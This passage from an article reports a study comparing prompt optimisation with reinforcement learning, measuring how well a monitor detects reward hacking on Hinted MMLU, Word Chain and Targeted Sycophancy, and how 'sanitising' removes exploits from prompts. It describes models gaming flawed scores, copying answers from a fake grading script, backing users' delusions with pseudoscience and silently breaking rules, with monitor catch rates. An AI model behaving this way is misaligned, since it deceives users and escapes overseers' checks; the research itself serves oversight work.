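Most of the searches included instructions to look for exploits, because the models that rewrote the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting them. Without those instructions, only one of nine searches on Targeted Sycophancy and one of nine on Word Chain produced prompts that caused the exploit more than 60% of the time. In that Word Chain search, the monitor caught 32% of the cases of reward hacking, compared with 93% when the optimiser was told to look for exploits. So the evidence that an ordinary search will produce prompts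 that describe the exploit they cause is good for Hinted MMLU but weak for the other two tasks.

### How this differs from training

Biddulph and Carroll also trained Qwen on the same flawed scores with reinforcement learning. Nobody can read what training adds to the weights, so the monitor read the model's written reasoning instead. On Word Chain, it caught about 1% of the reward hacking by models that did it often. On Targeted Sycophancy, it caught 45% of the reward hacking by the models that did it most. The researchers estimate that using Claude Opus 5 as the monitor would raise this to about 75%, which is still below the figure for optimised prompts.

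The comparison favours prompts, because the researchers chose exploits simple enough for a model to use without reasoning about them. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, they expect a model's reasoning to reveal as much as an optimised prompt would. Training also scored higher than any prompt on two of the three tasks, though it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model.

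Another advantage of a prompt is that a developer can read all of it before the first user sees an answer. A model's reasoning covers one request at a time, so a reviewer may never see the request that triggers the exploit. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, an informal account of the work, uses the term "legible learning" for methods that store what they learn as readable text. Long prompts are harder to check, so the researchers had a model delete passages that didn't affect the score. Most prompts could lose over half their length, keep at least 95% of their score and still describe the exploit.

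### Editing the exploit out

A developer can also delete a bad instruction from a prompt, which isn't possible with something a model has learned in its weights. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the exploit from each optimised prompt and leave the rest alone, which they call sanitising. On all three tasks, sanitising reduced reward hacking and raised the true score, which measures what the researchers actually wanted.

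When Gemini had only a general definition of reward hacking and had to find the exploit itself, most of the benefit disappeared on Word Chain, but the results on Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy changed little.

| Word Chain prompt | True score | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitised, with the exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sanitised, general definition only | 0.41 | 43% |

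Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless unless the reader knows that every user asks for criticism. A developer reviewing a prompt therefore also needs to know what users will ask for.

Some prompts also encouraged an exploit without describing it, most often after sanitising had removed the main instruction but missed related wording. One Hinted MMLU prompt called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made Qwen copy the answer from a fake grading script more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a prompt that recommended words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led Qwen to support delusions with pseudoscience.

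In an earlier version of Word Chain, some prompts combined two rules that were each reasonable alone: never use a weak connection, and always make the chain three words long. When Qwen couldn't follow both, it usually used a weak connection without saying so. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice such instructions, but they didn't test this with people.

A prompt may also contain no sign of an exploit that the model already uses. In the same earlier version, Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever the system prompt was, so the optimiser did not need to add an instruction against self-criticism. A developer reading the prompt would have found nothing wrong with it.
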